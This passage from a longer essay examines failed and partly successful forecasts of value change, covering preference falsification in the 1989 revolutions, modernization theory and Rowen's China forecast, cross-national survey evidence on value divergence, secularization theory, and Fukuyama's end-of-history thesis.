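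Once the process began, it went much as the model would suggest. Hungary opened its border with Austria in the summer, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann, whose work Helbing discusses, argued that those who stayed behind learned from this exodus of ordinary people how unpopular the government was. They would have learned less from a protest by a known dissident, who would have protested anyway. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October and about 120,000 a week later.

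Success in one country encouraged people in the next. Shelli Gimelstein's summary of Kuran's article, reproduced in the blog post *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, adds that government concessions led protesters to ask for more. Preference falsification, which had protected the regimes, now worked against them because officials began to hide whatever loyalty they still felt.

Other scholars emphasize different causes. Chirot, in *What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?*, considers economic failure the most visible cause but thinks the fundamental one was moral decay and the governments' loss of legitimacy. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues that, outside Poland, the opposition hardly mattered and the communist establishment brought down its own system. A review essay in The New York Review of Books quotes his comparison of East Germany to "a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank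 run" and objects that he takes the argument too far.

These accounts mostly explain why the governments were weak, while Kuran explains why the weakness stayed hidden and then became visible all at once. Kotkin's image of a bank run fits the threshold model well, because depositors with private doubts leave their money in the bank until they see enough other people withdrawing theirs.

### What conformity reveals about values

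The model cannot be used to predict when, or whether, a revolution will happen. That would require knowing everyone's threshold, and people who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from researchers. Governments kept what little they knew to themselves. Readers of an official bulletin of opinion research in Czechoslovakia were told that its contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Kuran concluded that revolutions would continue to surprise the world, and later wrote that a theory able to predict them accurately would prove him wrong.

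The theory is hard to test because it can explain either calm or revolt by whether people had reached their thresholds. It also takes private opinions as given, so it cannot explain why people came to dislike communism or what they would want in its place.

There was some evidence of private opinion, however. Surveys of East Europeans travelling abroad, published in 1983, suggested that communist parties would win at most about a tenth of the vote in free elections. Anyone who trusted these surveys could have known that much of the apparent support for communism was insincere, but not when the governments would fall, which took another six years. Early in 1990 Kuran had a question added to a poll of East Germans, and 76 per cent replied that the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

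Outward conformity is therefore poor evidence about values wherever dissent is risky, because it shows what people believe is safe to say. A lack of protest may also reflect how tightly a government controls its people. Helbing compared 2,226 yearly records from authoritarian countries and estimated about 1.5 protests per million people a year under the harshest governments, against 5.6 under the mildest. His protest data come from news reports, which probably miss more protests in closed countries, so the real difference may be smaller. He also suggests that uprisings in tightly controlled countries are larger and faster when they occur, but that result comes from a simulation.

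The Soviet bloc's apparent consensus on values, which lasted forty years and ended in 1989, depended on fear and on people's ignorance of one another's opinions. Many citizens shared little of it, so the bloc should not count as a real consensus that broke up. A government that could silence whoever protested first, as AI surveillance might one day allow, could keep up the appearance of consensus.

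The same caution applies to the enthusiasm that followed. Once the opposition is winning, people who were content under the old government have good reason to claim that they always hated it. In the winter of 1989–90, Eastern Europe seemed almost unanimous in rejecting communism. Yet voters returned parties descended from the old ruling parties to power in Lithuania in 1992, Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994. Those parties now accepted elections and private business, so people who voted for them were not voting to restore the old system. But many people evidently had more mixed feelings about the past than the crowds of 1989 suggested.

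## Modernization and the expected spread of Western values

Kerr and Tinbergen compared countries that already had large industries. Modernization theorists made the broader forecast that poor countries would acquire much the same values and institutions as rich ones as they developed. Most rich countries in the 1950s were Western, so these theorists were in effect predicting that Western values would spread with wealth.

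### One road to modernity

The sociologist Daniel Lerner based *The Passing of Traditional Society* (1958) on interviews in six Middle Eastern countries. Interviewers asked people what they would do if they edited a newspaper or governed their country. Some answered readily, while others found the idea absurd. Lerner called the ability to imagine oneself in someone else's situation "empathy", and thought modern life depended on it. In his account, people moved to cities, learned to read, and then followed newspapers and radio, which showed them lives unlike their own. Once they could picture themselves living differently, they would want better jobs and a say in politics. Lerner took America as the model for this change, writing that "What America is... the modernizing Middle East seeks to become." *"Traditional Society" in the Middle East* (2010), a critical study of American writing on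 development, uses this line as its epigraph.

Lerner was more careful ten years later, in his part of *Modernization*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Coleman and Dore. He listed five traits that he thought most scholars considered modern: self-sustaining economic growth, public participation in politics, secular and rational norms, freedom to move between places and social ranks, and a personality suited to such a society. But he wrote that developing countries chose among several pictures of their future, including the Soviet and Chinese ones, and that they often failed to make imported institutions work. A country that copied the Soviet Union could have growth and social mobility without free elections, so the five traits did not have to develop together.

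Seymour Martin Lipset, who also announced the end of ideology, made the best-known argument linking modernization to democracy. In 1959 he showed that stable democracies were on average richer, more urban and better educated than other countries in the same part of the world. He thought that prosperity and schooling made poorer citizens more patient and less attracted to extremists, while a larger middle class moderated political conflict. The economist Walt Rostow placed all societies on the same five-stage path from traditional society to mass consumption, though his stages were mostly economic.

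For *Becoming Modern* (1974), Alex Inkeles and David Smith interviewed almost 6,000 men in six developing countries. They found that men with more schooling and more years of factory work had a more "modern" outlook, which included openness to new experience, planning ahead, and confidence that people can improve their own lives. But a man can plan ahead and trust science while still believing that children must obey and that divorce is wrong. The study is therefore better evidence that schools and factories produce similar workers than that they produce Western views of the family.

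### Inglehart and Welzel's revision

By the 1990s researchers could compare values directly, using the World Values Survey. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, analysed 65 societies and found that economic development was associated with more tolerance, trust and political participation. Yet values still differed between countries with Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian and communist pasts in ways that wealth did not explain. Members of different religions within the same country differed much less than countries did from one another. Inglehart and Baker concluded that these traditions had become part of national cultures, which schools and mass media passed on to everyone. They called cultural change path dependent, meaning that a society's later values depend partly on earlier events that could easily have gone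 differently.

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel used these findings to revise the theory. They argued that people who grow up unsure of surviving give priority to security and conformity, while those who grow up with enough food, income and schooling take survival for granted and care more about choosing how to live. Because people largely keep the priorities they form when young, a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. Welzel later used the term "emancipative values" for values that put individual choice above obedience to the group.

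The survey data supported this account of generational change. In rich countries, younger people generally valued self-expression much more than older people did, while in poor countries without sustained growth, young and old hardly differed. People also did not become more traditional as they aged, which counts against the simpler explanation that people are liberal because they are young.

Inglehart and Welzel abandoned the idea that modernization always pushes values in one direction. Industrialization weakened religious authority, but it helped fascism and communism as well as democracy. Only the later shift from factory work to service and knowledge work brought a strong demand for personal freedom. They also thought threats to survival could reverse the process and make people more authoritarian.

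They did not expect a uniform world, and wrote that most poor countries and many post-Soviet ones had seen little of the trend toward individual choice. If rich countries keep changing while poor ones stay poor, the theory predicts a growing gap in values between them. The theory is more plausible than Lerner's but harder to refute, because when a country fails to change, a defender can attribute this to its traditions or its lack of growth. To their credit, they published predictions of how people in 120 societies would answer the 2005–06 survey before the results were available.

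### Rowen's forecast of a free China

In 1996 Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor of public policy, predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. In a short version of his argument for the Hoover Institution, he argued that richer countries are generally freer, apart from those that depend on oil. If China kept growing, its output per person would reach $7,000 by 2015, a level at which he thought democracy had become stable everywhere. He expected China's freedom score to be about 33 out of 100 by then, the same as Taiwan's in 1984, and to rise much higher soon after. He saw early signs in China's village elections, legal reforms and increasingly commercial media. But he allowed that China "might just be different".

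*The Growth of Freedoms in China* (Rowen, 2001) specified that Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on political rights and civil liberties, would rate China at least "Partly Free". Rowen also recalculated China's future income and moved the predicted date to 2020. He joked that China might seem to be getting no closer to democracy, since the date had moved later by about one year per year. *When will the Chinese people be free?* (Rowen, 2007) returned to 2015 for "Partly Free" and predicted that China would be "Free" by 2025.

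All of these dates have now passed. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), which covers events in 2025, rates China "Not Free", with 9 points out of 100. China scores minus 2 out of 40 for political rights because Freedom House deducts three points for the government's efforts to change the ethnic make-up of minority regions. The law still provides for the village elections that encouraged Rowen, but independent candidates often face intimidation, fraud or detention.

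Slow growth cannot explain why Rowen's prediction failed, because China's output per person was well above his threshold by 2020. The weak point was his inference that countries become freer as they get richer. In 1998 all 31 countries with output above $7,500 per person were at least Partly Free, but comparing countries in a single year does not show what happens when a dictatorship gets richer.

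Rowen cited research by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues showing that democracies almost never collapse once they are rich. That alone could produce the pattern, even if growth never caused a dictatorship to fall. If dictatorships ended at the same rate at every income level, but the democracies that replaced them lasted only in rich countries, most rich countries would be democracies after several decades. Przeworski and Fernando Limongi made this argument in 1997, though other political scientists have since disputed it. Rowen conceded that no strong theory explained the link.

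*The Longest March* (2018) reran Rowen's model and found that it did not predict a democratic China before 2030–35. A supporter of modernization theory could therefore say that the real test is still to come, but this does not defend Rowen's own predictions, which used the lower standard of "Partly Free".

### Convergence and parallel change

Inkeles warned against mistaking parallel change for convergence. In 1981 he distinguished several other patterns, which *Convergence Theories* sets out. Countries may approach a common point from the same side or from opposite sides. They may all pass some threshold and still differ above it. They may also move apart, or their paths may cross and then separate.

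Parallel change leaves the gap between countries unchanged, but it supports part of modernization theory because it suggests that similar conditions affect different societies in similar ways.

Four comparisons that Jackson and Medvedev made using the World Values Survey show how much the pattern can vary. The figures for obedience and responsibility are the percentages of people who named each as an important quality in children. The other figures are average ratings from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

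| Value | Earlier | Later | Gap | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | 7 → 31 points | Paths cross, then separate |
| Divorce | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.59 | Same direction, wider gap |
| Homosexuality | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.30 | Same direction, wider gap |
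| Responsibility | Canada 53%, Hong Kong 19% | Canada 47%, Hong Kong 52% | 34 → 5 points | Convergence from opposite directions |

Canada and Hong Kong are a useful test because their incomes rose together, from about $25,000 per person in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. The gap in their acceptance of homosexuality still grew by half, but they nearly converged on responsibility. A writer could therefore argue for either divergence or convergence by picking only one of these questions.

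### Four decades of survey answers

Jackson and Medvedev avoided this problem by using 40 questions that the survey asked in all seven waves. They found that countries moved apart on 27 of them, based on answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Each wave interviewed new people, so the study tracked changes in countries rather than in individuals.

They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the standard deviation to measure the spread of the countries' averages. The spread increased most on questions about personal freedom. Between the first and last waves, it grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. The other three of the seven values that diverged most were divorce, suicide and abortion. Questions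 more closely related to emancipative values diverged faster (a correlation of 0.54), while a question's connection to secular values made no significant difference. On the seven questions that diverged most, average answers became more permissive in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but stayed roughly the same in Asia and Africa.

A second measure gave the same overall result. Jackson and Medvedev took the global median for each question and calculated how far each country was from it. In one wave, for example, the median for the importance of hard work in children was 0.55 and Albania's average was 0.57, a distance of 0.02. The average distance across all the questions grew over time. Richer countries were further from the median, a pattern that held in Europe but not in Asia or Africa, where the samples were smaller. Wealth seems to have moved Western countries' values away from those of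 the rest of the world without moving other countries' values in the same direction.

Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. The statistical effect of geographic closeness on similarity in values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last. Wealth was still the strongest predictor of which countries resembled each other, as Inglehart and Welzel would expect, but countries with similar religions also had similar values, even after accounting for wealth and location.

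The overall divergence was modest. Across all 40 questions, the spread grew by an average of only 0.004 per wave on the scale from 0 to 1, so the large percentages describe a few unusual values. In 33 countries with data from all three decades, values moved apart between the 1990s and 2000s, but the spread did not change significantly between the 2000s and 2010s.

### How far to trust the result

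The survey reached many more countries in later waves, growing from 11 in the first to 52 in the last in one of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses. Adding more varied countries can increase the measured differences between countries even if nobody changes their mind. They therefore repeated the analysis with countries that had taken part in at least three, four or five waves, and with the fixed group of 33, and still found divergence. The finding of divergence is therefore fairly secure, but the exact figure of 141 per cent is less certain because it depends on the small first wave.

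The measured divergence also depends on which questions the survey asked. The survey grew out of a European project, and several of its questions concern sexual and family morality, on which Western opinion was about to change quickly. It would have shown less divergence if it had asked more about matters on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether theft is wrong. The method gives every country equal weight, so the Netherlands counts as much as India.

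The divergence may also be temporary. Suppose two countries both rate the acceptability of homosexuality at 0.1. One rises to 0.7 over forty years, and the other makes the same change over the next forty. A study that ended halfway through would find a large divergence, even though the two countries eventually agree. The recent slowdown is consistent with this pattern, but also with Western countries ceasing to change and the others never following. Inglehart and Welzel found that the values of young and old hardly differed in poor countries without growth, which gives little reason to expect those countries to catch up soon. Judging by Hong Kong, growth may not close the gap either.

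Other researchers have found individualism rising around the world. Santos, Varnum and Grossmann (2017) studied 78 countries and concluded that individualism was rising in most of them, although large cultural differences remained. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries in the 1990s and 2010s. They found a general shift toward traits typical of rich Western countries, but its size depended on which set of questions they used. Both results are compatible with divergence, because all countries can become more individualistic while the most individualistic ones change fastest, but they make it less likely that values in the rest of the world are staying the same.

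### Europe's new dividing line

*Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) used European surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that the former Iron Curtain no longer separated two cultures. Formerly communist countries that joined the European Union had moved toward Western Europe's support for emancipative values, while a new and rapidly growing gap had opened between the Union and its eastern neighbours.

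They attribute the split to identity and political rivalry as well as income. Countries on the losing side of the Cold War could join the West or find reasons to be proud of being different. Poland and Hungary wanted to join, and membership brought money, legal protections and contact with Western Europeans. Russia's rulers increasingly presented individual freedom in matters such as sexuality as foreign, and made resistance to it part of national identity.

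Akaliyski and Welzel drew on Samuel Huntington's 1996 prediction that Europe would divide along the old border between Western and Orthodox Christianity. But Bulgaria and Romania, both mainly Orthodox, joined the European Union in 2007, so a country's religious history did not determine which side it took.

This explanation gives governments more influence than the one Welzel offered with Inglehart in 2005, when they argued that people's values shaped political institutions more than the reverse. If rulers can also strengthen or weaken those values, as the later study suggests, growth may change a society less when its government is determined to resist. The study cannot easily separate the effects of government campaigns from those of religion, prosperity and EU membership, because the countries that joined the EU differed from their neighbours in all these respects.

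### National averages and educated elites

In *Modernization Does Not Erase Cultural Differences. It Amplifies Them* (2026), the behavioural scientist Thomas Talhelm argues that modernization itself can increase cultural differences. He compared parts of China that traditionally grew rice with parts that grew wheat. Rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour, which he thinks made their culture more collective. Census data on divorce, people living alone and three-generation households show that the difference between these regions has grown since the 1980s, even though few Chinese people now farm.

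Talhelm compares economic growth to water on a seed, because it helps whatever is already there grow. As families get richer, one that values living together can buy a home large enough to include the grandparents, while one that values independence can buy two flats. The census evidence is valuable because it records how people live rather than what they tell interviewers, but it covers only one country and a few habits. His evidence for worldwide divergence comes from the same survey that Jackson and Medvedev used, so it is not independent confirmation.

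National averages can also hide agreement among people with similar schooling. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna compared the values of almost 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70 per cent of the countries, more educated people were significantly closer to American values than less educated people were. Russians with degrees, for example, were much closer to them than Russians with little schooling were. Higher education did not bring people closer to the values of China, Russia or India. Income and social status showed no similar link to Western values.

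This result fits Lerner's emphasis on literacy and the media better than it fits theories that rely on income. Muthukrishna thinks school systems around the world still reflect their Western origins. But the comparison cannot prove that education changed anyone's values, because people who already hold Western views may be more likely to go to university.

In *World Value Drift*, Robin Hanson, who doubts that AI would lock in values, called Jackson and Medvedev's findings mildly good news for the diversity of values, because the rest of the world was not following the rich West. But he thought the world's elites were probably much closer to the Western trend than other people were, and that ordinary people tend to follow elites eventually. He also thought the remaining diversity was far too low, given how weakly competition now selects among cultures.

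White and Muthukrishna's findings support Hanson's guess about elites, if education is a fair indicator of elite status, but not his expectation that everyone else will follow. Value lock-in depends on what powerful people want, so agreement among elites could matter even while national averages diverge. But many of the most powerful people are not part of that agreement. Vladimir Putin, for example, has a law degree but has made opposition to Western liberal values a theme of his rule.

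## The expected disappearance of religion

Many modernization theorists also expected religion to fade as countries became richer and better educated, a view sociologists call secularization theory. Peter Berger, an American sociologist who helped develop the theory, stated its central idea in *Secularism in retreat* (1996): modernization necessarily makes religion decline, both in society and in people's minds.

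Proponents of the theory give several reasons for this. Science explains things that people once attributed to God, such as disease and the origin of the world. Medicine, insurance and the welfare state provide security that people used to seek through prayer. In the 1960s, Berger added an argument about pluralism, meaning that people with different beliefs live side by side. A villager whose neighbours all share his faith can take it for granted. If he moves to a city, he meets people who believe other things, or nothing, and his faith becomes a choice he could reverse.

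Predictions that religion would disappear are much older than sociology. In *Secularization, R.I.P.* (1999), the sociologist Rodney Stark traces them to Thomas Woolston, an English clergyman who predicted in about 1710 that Christianity would be gone by 1900. Frederick the Great thought it would happen sooner, and Voltaire expected religion to end within fifty years. In 1822 Thomas Jefferson predicted that every young man then living in the United States would die a Unitarian. Later writers were vaguer about dates. In the 1960s the anthropologist Anthony Wallace thought religion would become extinct, but that this might take several hundred years.

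### Berger's forecast and retraction

Berger made a more specific prediction in "A Bleak Outlook Is Seen for Religion", a New York Times article published on 25 February 1968. He said that by the 21st century believers would probably survive "only in small sects, huddled together" against a worldwide secular culture. He compared the believer's situation to that of a Tibetan astrologer on a long visit to an American university.

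By 1974 Berger was writing that he and others had overestimated how far secularization had gone and how irreversible it was. In the Berkley Center's *A Discussion with Peter Berger* (2015), he recalled that it took him close to twenty years to give up the theory. He had been struck by the American counterculture, which seemed religious to him, and by Pentecostalism, a Protestant movement known for ecstatic worship and spiritual healing. His own liberal Lutheran faith hardly changed.

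By 1996 he was calling the theory "essentially mistaken". His main evidence was the growth of Evangelical Protestantism and the revival of Islam. Latin America had 40 to 50 million Evangelicals, most of them the first Protestants in their families. The Islamic revival was strong in modern cities, and in Egypt and Turkey the women who began to wear the veil were often daughters of secular professionals. This counted against the theory, which implied that educated city-dwellers would be the first to lose their faith.

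Berger also argued that if modern people found the supernatural hard to believe, churches that played it down should have done best. Instead, liberal Protestant churches had shrunk while stricter ones had grown. This is weaker evidence than the revivals, because strict churches can attract a growing share of believers even while the total number falls.

Berger allowed two exceptions: Western Europe, and an international class of people with Western-style higher education, especially in the humanities and social sciences. He thought the second might explain how the mistake had arisen. An American foundation had paid for a huge study of religious fundamentalists, apparently because its officials found such people strange. Berger thought secular professors were the ones who needed explaining, since they were rare and passionate believers were common. Bell had at least limited his claim of consensus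 to Western intellectuals, whereas secularization theorists had assumed that everyone else would become as secular as their colleagues.

In *Secularization Falsified*, an essay for First Things, Berger concluded that modernity necessarily brings pluralism but not unbelief. He also made a new forecast in 1996, saying there was no reason to expect the 21st century to be less religious than his own time.

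### Whether he needed to retract

Steve Bruce, a sociologist at the University of Aberdeen, thought Berger had abandoned a sound theory and called his reply *The curious case of the unnecessary recantation* (2001). In a later interview, *The Decline of Religion* (2013), Bruce rejected the common belief that the theory predicts the death of religion. He saw it as an explanation of how religion changed in Western industrial democracies as they modernized.

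On this reading, Pentecostals in Guatemala are not evidence against the theory, because Guatemala is not a rich industrial democracy. But the 1968 forecast was about the whole world, so this defence does not apply to it. The defence also leaves open what will happen in countries that have yet to modernize. Berger wrote in The American Interest in 2015 that Bruce had not persuaded him to "recant my recantation". He agreed that the theory fitted Western Europe, but thought that he and his colleagues had wrongly generalized from it to the whole world. The two men disagreed mainly about whether Western Europe was an exception or was ahead of everyone else.

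Stark argued that religion had not declined even in Europe, because there had never been an age of faith. Medieval peasants rarely went to church, he said, and one thirteenth-century friar advised preachers to reach people at markets and tournaments. If Stark is right, religion has not declined steadily since the Middle Ages, but Europeans could still have become less religious after 1950.

The United States was a better counterexample, because it was rich, scientifically advanced and devout. Stark wrote that its rate of church membership had doubled since the 1830s. The counterexample has since become much weaker. According to Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), the Christian share of the US population fell from 78.3 to 64.0 per cent over that decade, while the share with no religion rose from 16.5 to 29.7 per cent.

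Pew's surveys after 2020 show the Christian share roughly level, so the decline may have paused. Chapman University's *Is There a New Religious Revival?* (2026) argues that a revival is beginning. A few level years are consistent with either a pause or a reversal. But younger Americans are still less likely than older ones to be Christian, so the share will fall again as older generations die unless the young become more religious.

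### Decline in three steps

In 2025, Jörg Stolz of the University of Lausanne and three colleagues published a broader test in Nature Communications. Co-author Conrad Hackett, a demographer, describes it in Pew Research Center's *How religion declines around the world*. The team used Pew surveys conducted in 111 countries and territories between 2008 and 2023. In each place, they compared adults aged 18 to 39 with those aged 40 and over on three measures: whether people regularly attended services, considered religion very important in their lives, and identified with any religion.

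Stolz and his colleagues concluded that religion declines across generations in a fixed order. People first attend services less often, then religion matters less to them, and finally they stop identifying with it. According to Stolz and his colleagues, people are slower to give up a religious label because attending a service every week takes time and effort, while calling oneself a Lutheran takes almost none.

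| Stage | Example | Where younger adults are less religious |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Senegal | Attendance: 78% of older adults go weekly, and the figure for younger adults is 14 points lower |
| Middle | United States | Attendance, importance and belonging |
| Late | Denmark | Belonging: 79% of older adults have a religion, and the figure for younger adults is 26 points lower |

The study builds on an idea from the British social scientist David Voas, who compared secularization to the fall in birth and death rates, which began at different times in different countries but followed much the same course. The study therefore ranks countries from most to least religious and treats the ranking as a timeline, with Senegal at the start of secularization and Denmark near the end. It estimates that the whole process takes about 200 years.

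In Russia, Georgia, Moldova and other post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, younger adults do not show the expected pattern. The Soviet government had closed monasteries and killed or imprisoned tens of thousands of clergy, but religion survived in families and underground groups. In the University of Lausanne's *The great religious decline* (2025), Stolz explains the later revival by the crisis that followed the Soviet collapse. The Orthodox Church was one of the few institutions still working, and the new state used it to gain legitimacy. The revival supports the idea that insecurity makes people more religious, but it also shows that secularization can reverse, which Stark says the people who predicted it had ruled out.

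Israel is an exception for a different reason. Many older Israelis are secular Jews who came from the former Soviet Union, while a large share of younger ones have Orthodox or ultra-Orthodox parents. Younger Israelis are about as religious as older ones overall, but this need not mean that anyone's beliefs have changed.

### Age groups and generations

Comparing age groups at one time does not prove that each generation is less religious than the last. Suppose a survey finds that 60 per cent of people over 40 attend services weekly, but 40 per cent of younger people do. This result could have either of two explanations. People may attend more once they have children or start to think about death, in which case today's young adults will reach 60 per cent and a survey forty years from now will find the same two figures. Or people may keep the habits of their youth, in which case today's young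 adults will still be at 40 per cent in forty years, and the generation after them may be at 20.

Researchers can distinguish generational change from the effects of aging by surveying people born in the same years again when they are older. According to Nuffield College's *New study reveals religion declines across generations in three steps* (2025), the researchers further analyzed 17 countries with at least five waves of data from two long-running values surveys. They also repeated their work with those surveys in 58 countries, though this mainly guards against faults in Pew's questions. Stolz says that in Switzerland each group born ten years later is slightly less religious than the one before. The case for generational change is therefore good where long records exist, and it agrees with Inglehart and Welzel's finding that people do not become more traditional as they age. For most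 of the 111 countries, generational change remains an inference.

The shift from an age gap in attendance to an age gap in belonging also partly follows from arithmetic. Young and old cannot differ much in belonging where nearly everyone has a religion, as in Senegal, or in attendance where hardly anyone goes to church, as in Denmark. Countries where most people belong to a religion but few attend services are more informative, and they suggest that attendance falls first.

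The weakest part of the argument is the timeline. It relies on comparing different countries to predict how any one of them will change, much as Rowen did for China with a comparison from a single year. In Ethiopia, Nigeria, Niger and Mali, the age gaps are very small or even reversed. The researchers infer that these countries have not yet started to secularize, but the same data would fit countries that never will. Hackett acknowledges that it is unclear whether India and the Muslim-majority countries will move beyond the early stage or stay there for a long time.

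### The world since 2010

In Pew's count, which draws on more than 2,700 censuses and surveys, the share of the world's people with no religion rose from 23.3 per cent in 2010 to 24.2 per cent in 2020. The other 75.8 per cent still identified with a religion, whereas Berger had expected believers to remain only in small sects.

The global change was small, but some regional changes were much larger. The share of people with no religion rose by 13 percentage points to 30 per cent in North America and by 7 points to a quarter in Europe. It fell slightly in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Christians lost their majority in Britain, France, Australia and Uruguay.

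The world can become more religious even while every country in it becomes less so. For example, if two countries have 100 million people each, and one is 90 per cent religious and the other 40 per cent, then 65 per cent of their combined population is religious. If the more religious country doubles its population while its religious share falls to 85 per cent, and the other stays the same size while its share falls to 30 per cent, the combined share rises to about 67 per cent. The University of Oxford's *Global study uncovers common three-stage sequence in religious decline* notes that something like this could happen in the coming decades, because the most religious countries have the highest birth rates. Berger's 1996 forecast could then come true for the world as a whole even though Bruce was right about many individual countries.

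Pew Research Center projected that the religiously unaffiliated share of the world's population would shrink over the coming decades because religious people have more children. So far the share has grown, because so many people are leaving religion. Among adults under 55 in 117 countries and territories, 3.2 people had left religion for every one who was raised without a religion and later joined one. Higher birth rates among religious people may still outweigh these departures over the full period of the projection.

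Many people with no religious affiliation still hold religious beliefs or follow religious practices. Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) report in *Religiously unaffiliated population change* that 54 per cent of unaffiliated American adults believe in God or a universal spirit. In China, which has two-thirds of the world's unaffiliated people, 21 per cent of unaffiliated adults burn incense to deities at least a few times a year. Pew's figures measure affiliation, which Stolz and his colleagues think people give up last. The figures may therefore miss earlier losses of faith, as well as beliefs that people keep after they stop identifying with a religion.

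### Wrong about the date, right about the direction

Between 2010 and 2020, the religiously unaffiliated share of the population rose by at least 5 percentage points in 35 countries and did not fall by that much in any. If religious identity drifted at random, large falls would be roughly as common as large rises. If countries were also independent of one another, the chance that all 35 large changes would be rises is about 1 in 34 billion. Countries do influence one another, so the true odds are much less extreme, but random drift is still a poor explanation.

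Berger's 1968 forecast of religious decline has been right about the direction of change in most rich countries with a Christian past, including the United States, which critics had used as their best evidence against the theory. It was badly wrong about the speed, and there is still no sign of the end point it predicted. Anyone who concluded from Berger's retraction in the 1990s that Americans would stay as religious as they were would have made a worse prediction than someone who kept the old theory but ignored its dates.

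A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence that values change at random. This matters for lock-in because some of the change it would prevent may already be foreseeable. If a government had fixed American religious identity in 1990, it would have stopped a decline that secularization theorists had expected, though most sociologists of religion had abandoned their theory by then.

But defenders of almost any failed prediction can say that it was just early, and a process lasting 200 years gives them a long time to use that excuse. The newer version of the theory is better than Woolston's or Voltaire's because it makes claims that people can check along the way. In Senegal, for example, religion should start to matter less to young adults well before many of them stop calling themselves Muslims. If young Senegalese in 2060 are as devout as their grandparents, despite decades of growing security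 and schooling, the theory will have failed there.

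## The end of history

Whereas secularization theorists predicted that a set of beliefs would disappear, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama predicted that one would last. In "The End of History?", published in The National Interest in summer 1989, he argued that liberal democracy had defeated every rival ideal and that nothing would replace it. The Berlin Wall fell a few months later, and the essay made him famous.

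### What Fukuyama claimed

Fukuyama used "history" as Hegel and Marx had, to mean a single process in which societies move from one form to the next because each has faults that eventually destroy it. History in this sense ends when a society reaches a form without such faults. Fukuyama (1992) complained in *The End of History and the Last Man* that critics had cited the Tiananmen crackdown and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as proof that history was continuing, although he had never claimed that events would stop.

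His thesis combines three claims that could fail separately.

1. By 1989 people around the world had come to agree that liberal democracy is the legitimate form of government.
2. The ideal of liberal democracy "could not be improved on". Monarchy, fascism and communism had defective principles, while the injustices of democracies come from applying liberty and equality incompletely.
3. History will eventually lead "the greater part of humanity" to liberal democracy.

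In *Have we reached the end of history?*, Fukuyama (1989) wrote that liberalism had won mainly in the realm of ideas. He believed that one grand doctrine had triumphed, whereas Bell had thought the grand doctrines were exhausted. A dictatorship could therefore survive without counting against his claim, as long as nobody elsewhere wanted to copy it. Communist parties had won millions of votes in Italy and India, but no large party in either country campaigned to govern like the generals who ruled Burma in 1989.

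### Hegel's argument, as Kojève read it

Fukuyama took his reading of Hegel from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured in Paris in the 1930s. The argument starts from the idea that people want others to recognise their worth, as well as wanting food and safety, and that some will risk their lives for that recognition.

Imagine two people who meet before any society exists and fight purely for each other's recognition. One gives in because he fears death, and becomes the other's slave. Neither is satisfied, because the slave gets no recognition and the master gets it only from someone he does not regard as fully human. Hegel called a flaw like this a contradiction, and he thought every aristocratic society had this one.

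On this account, the American and French revolutions removed the contradiction by turning masters and slaves into citizens. Citizens recognise one another as equals, and the state confirms their equality by giving them the same rights. Once everyone has the recognition they wanted, nothing remains to drive history.

Kojève concluded that history had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussians at Jena and brought the principles of the French Revolution to Germany, and that everything since had only spread those principles. In *After the "end of history"*, the afterword to a 2006 edition of his book, Fukuyama thought Kojève was being mischievous. But the remark shows how much upheaval the argument can accommodate, since two world wars, Hitler and Stalin all came after 1806.

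### Why science was not enough

Fukuyama gave two arguments for his forecast that most of humanity would reach liberal democracy. The first begins with science, which accumulates because societies rarely forget their discoveries. A country risks defeat if it ignores new weapons and stays poor if it ignores new machines, so governments of every kind build schools, cities and bureaucracies. Fukuyama thought central planning could produce an economy like Europe's in the 1950s but not one based on information and constant innovation. He therefore expected that countries would eventually have to adopt markets.

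Much of this resembles what Kerr and his colleagues argued in 1960, but they also expected industrialisation to lead to shared power. Fukuyama saw that it need not. Bismarck's Germany and Meiji Japan industrialised under authoritarian governments, while the United States became a democracy before it had much industry.

Fukuyama used his other argument, about recognition, to explain why people choose democracy. Plato used the word *thymos* for the part of the soul that feels pride, shame and anger, and Fukuyama thought that education and rising living standards strengthen its demand for recognition. South Korea fits this well. Incomes there multiplied under military rule, so people who wanted only wealth had little reason to complain. Yet in June 1987 office workers joined students in street protests, and the government agreed to a direct presidential election.

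Halliday, in *An Encounter with Fukuyama*, objected that Fukuyama's whole argument rests on a theory of the human mind. The weak point in that theory is the step from wanting recognition to wanting equal recognition. Fukuyama himself distinguished isothymia, the desire to be recognised as an equal, from megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as superior. People can also get recognition through a nation or a faith. A Russian who felt proud when his country annexed Crimea in 2014 got recognition from a government that gave him no real choice at elections. Fukuyama considered this kind of recognition less rational because it depends on arbitrary distinctions between groups. But that is a judgement about what people should want, so it doesn't support his forecast, which depends on what they actually want.

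### Democracy since 2000

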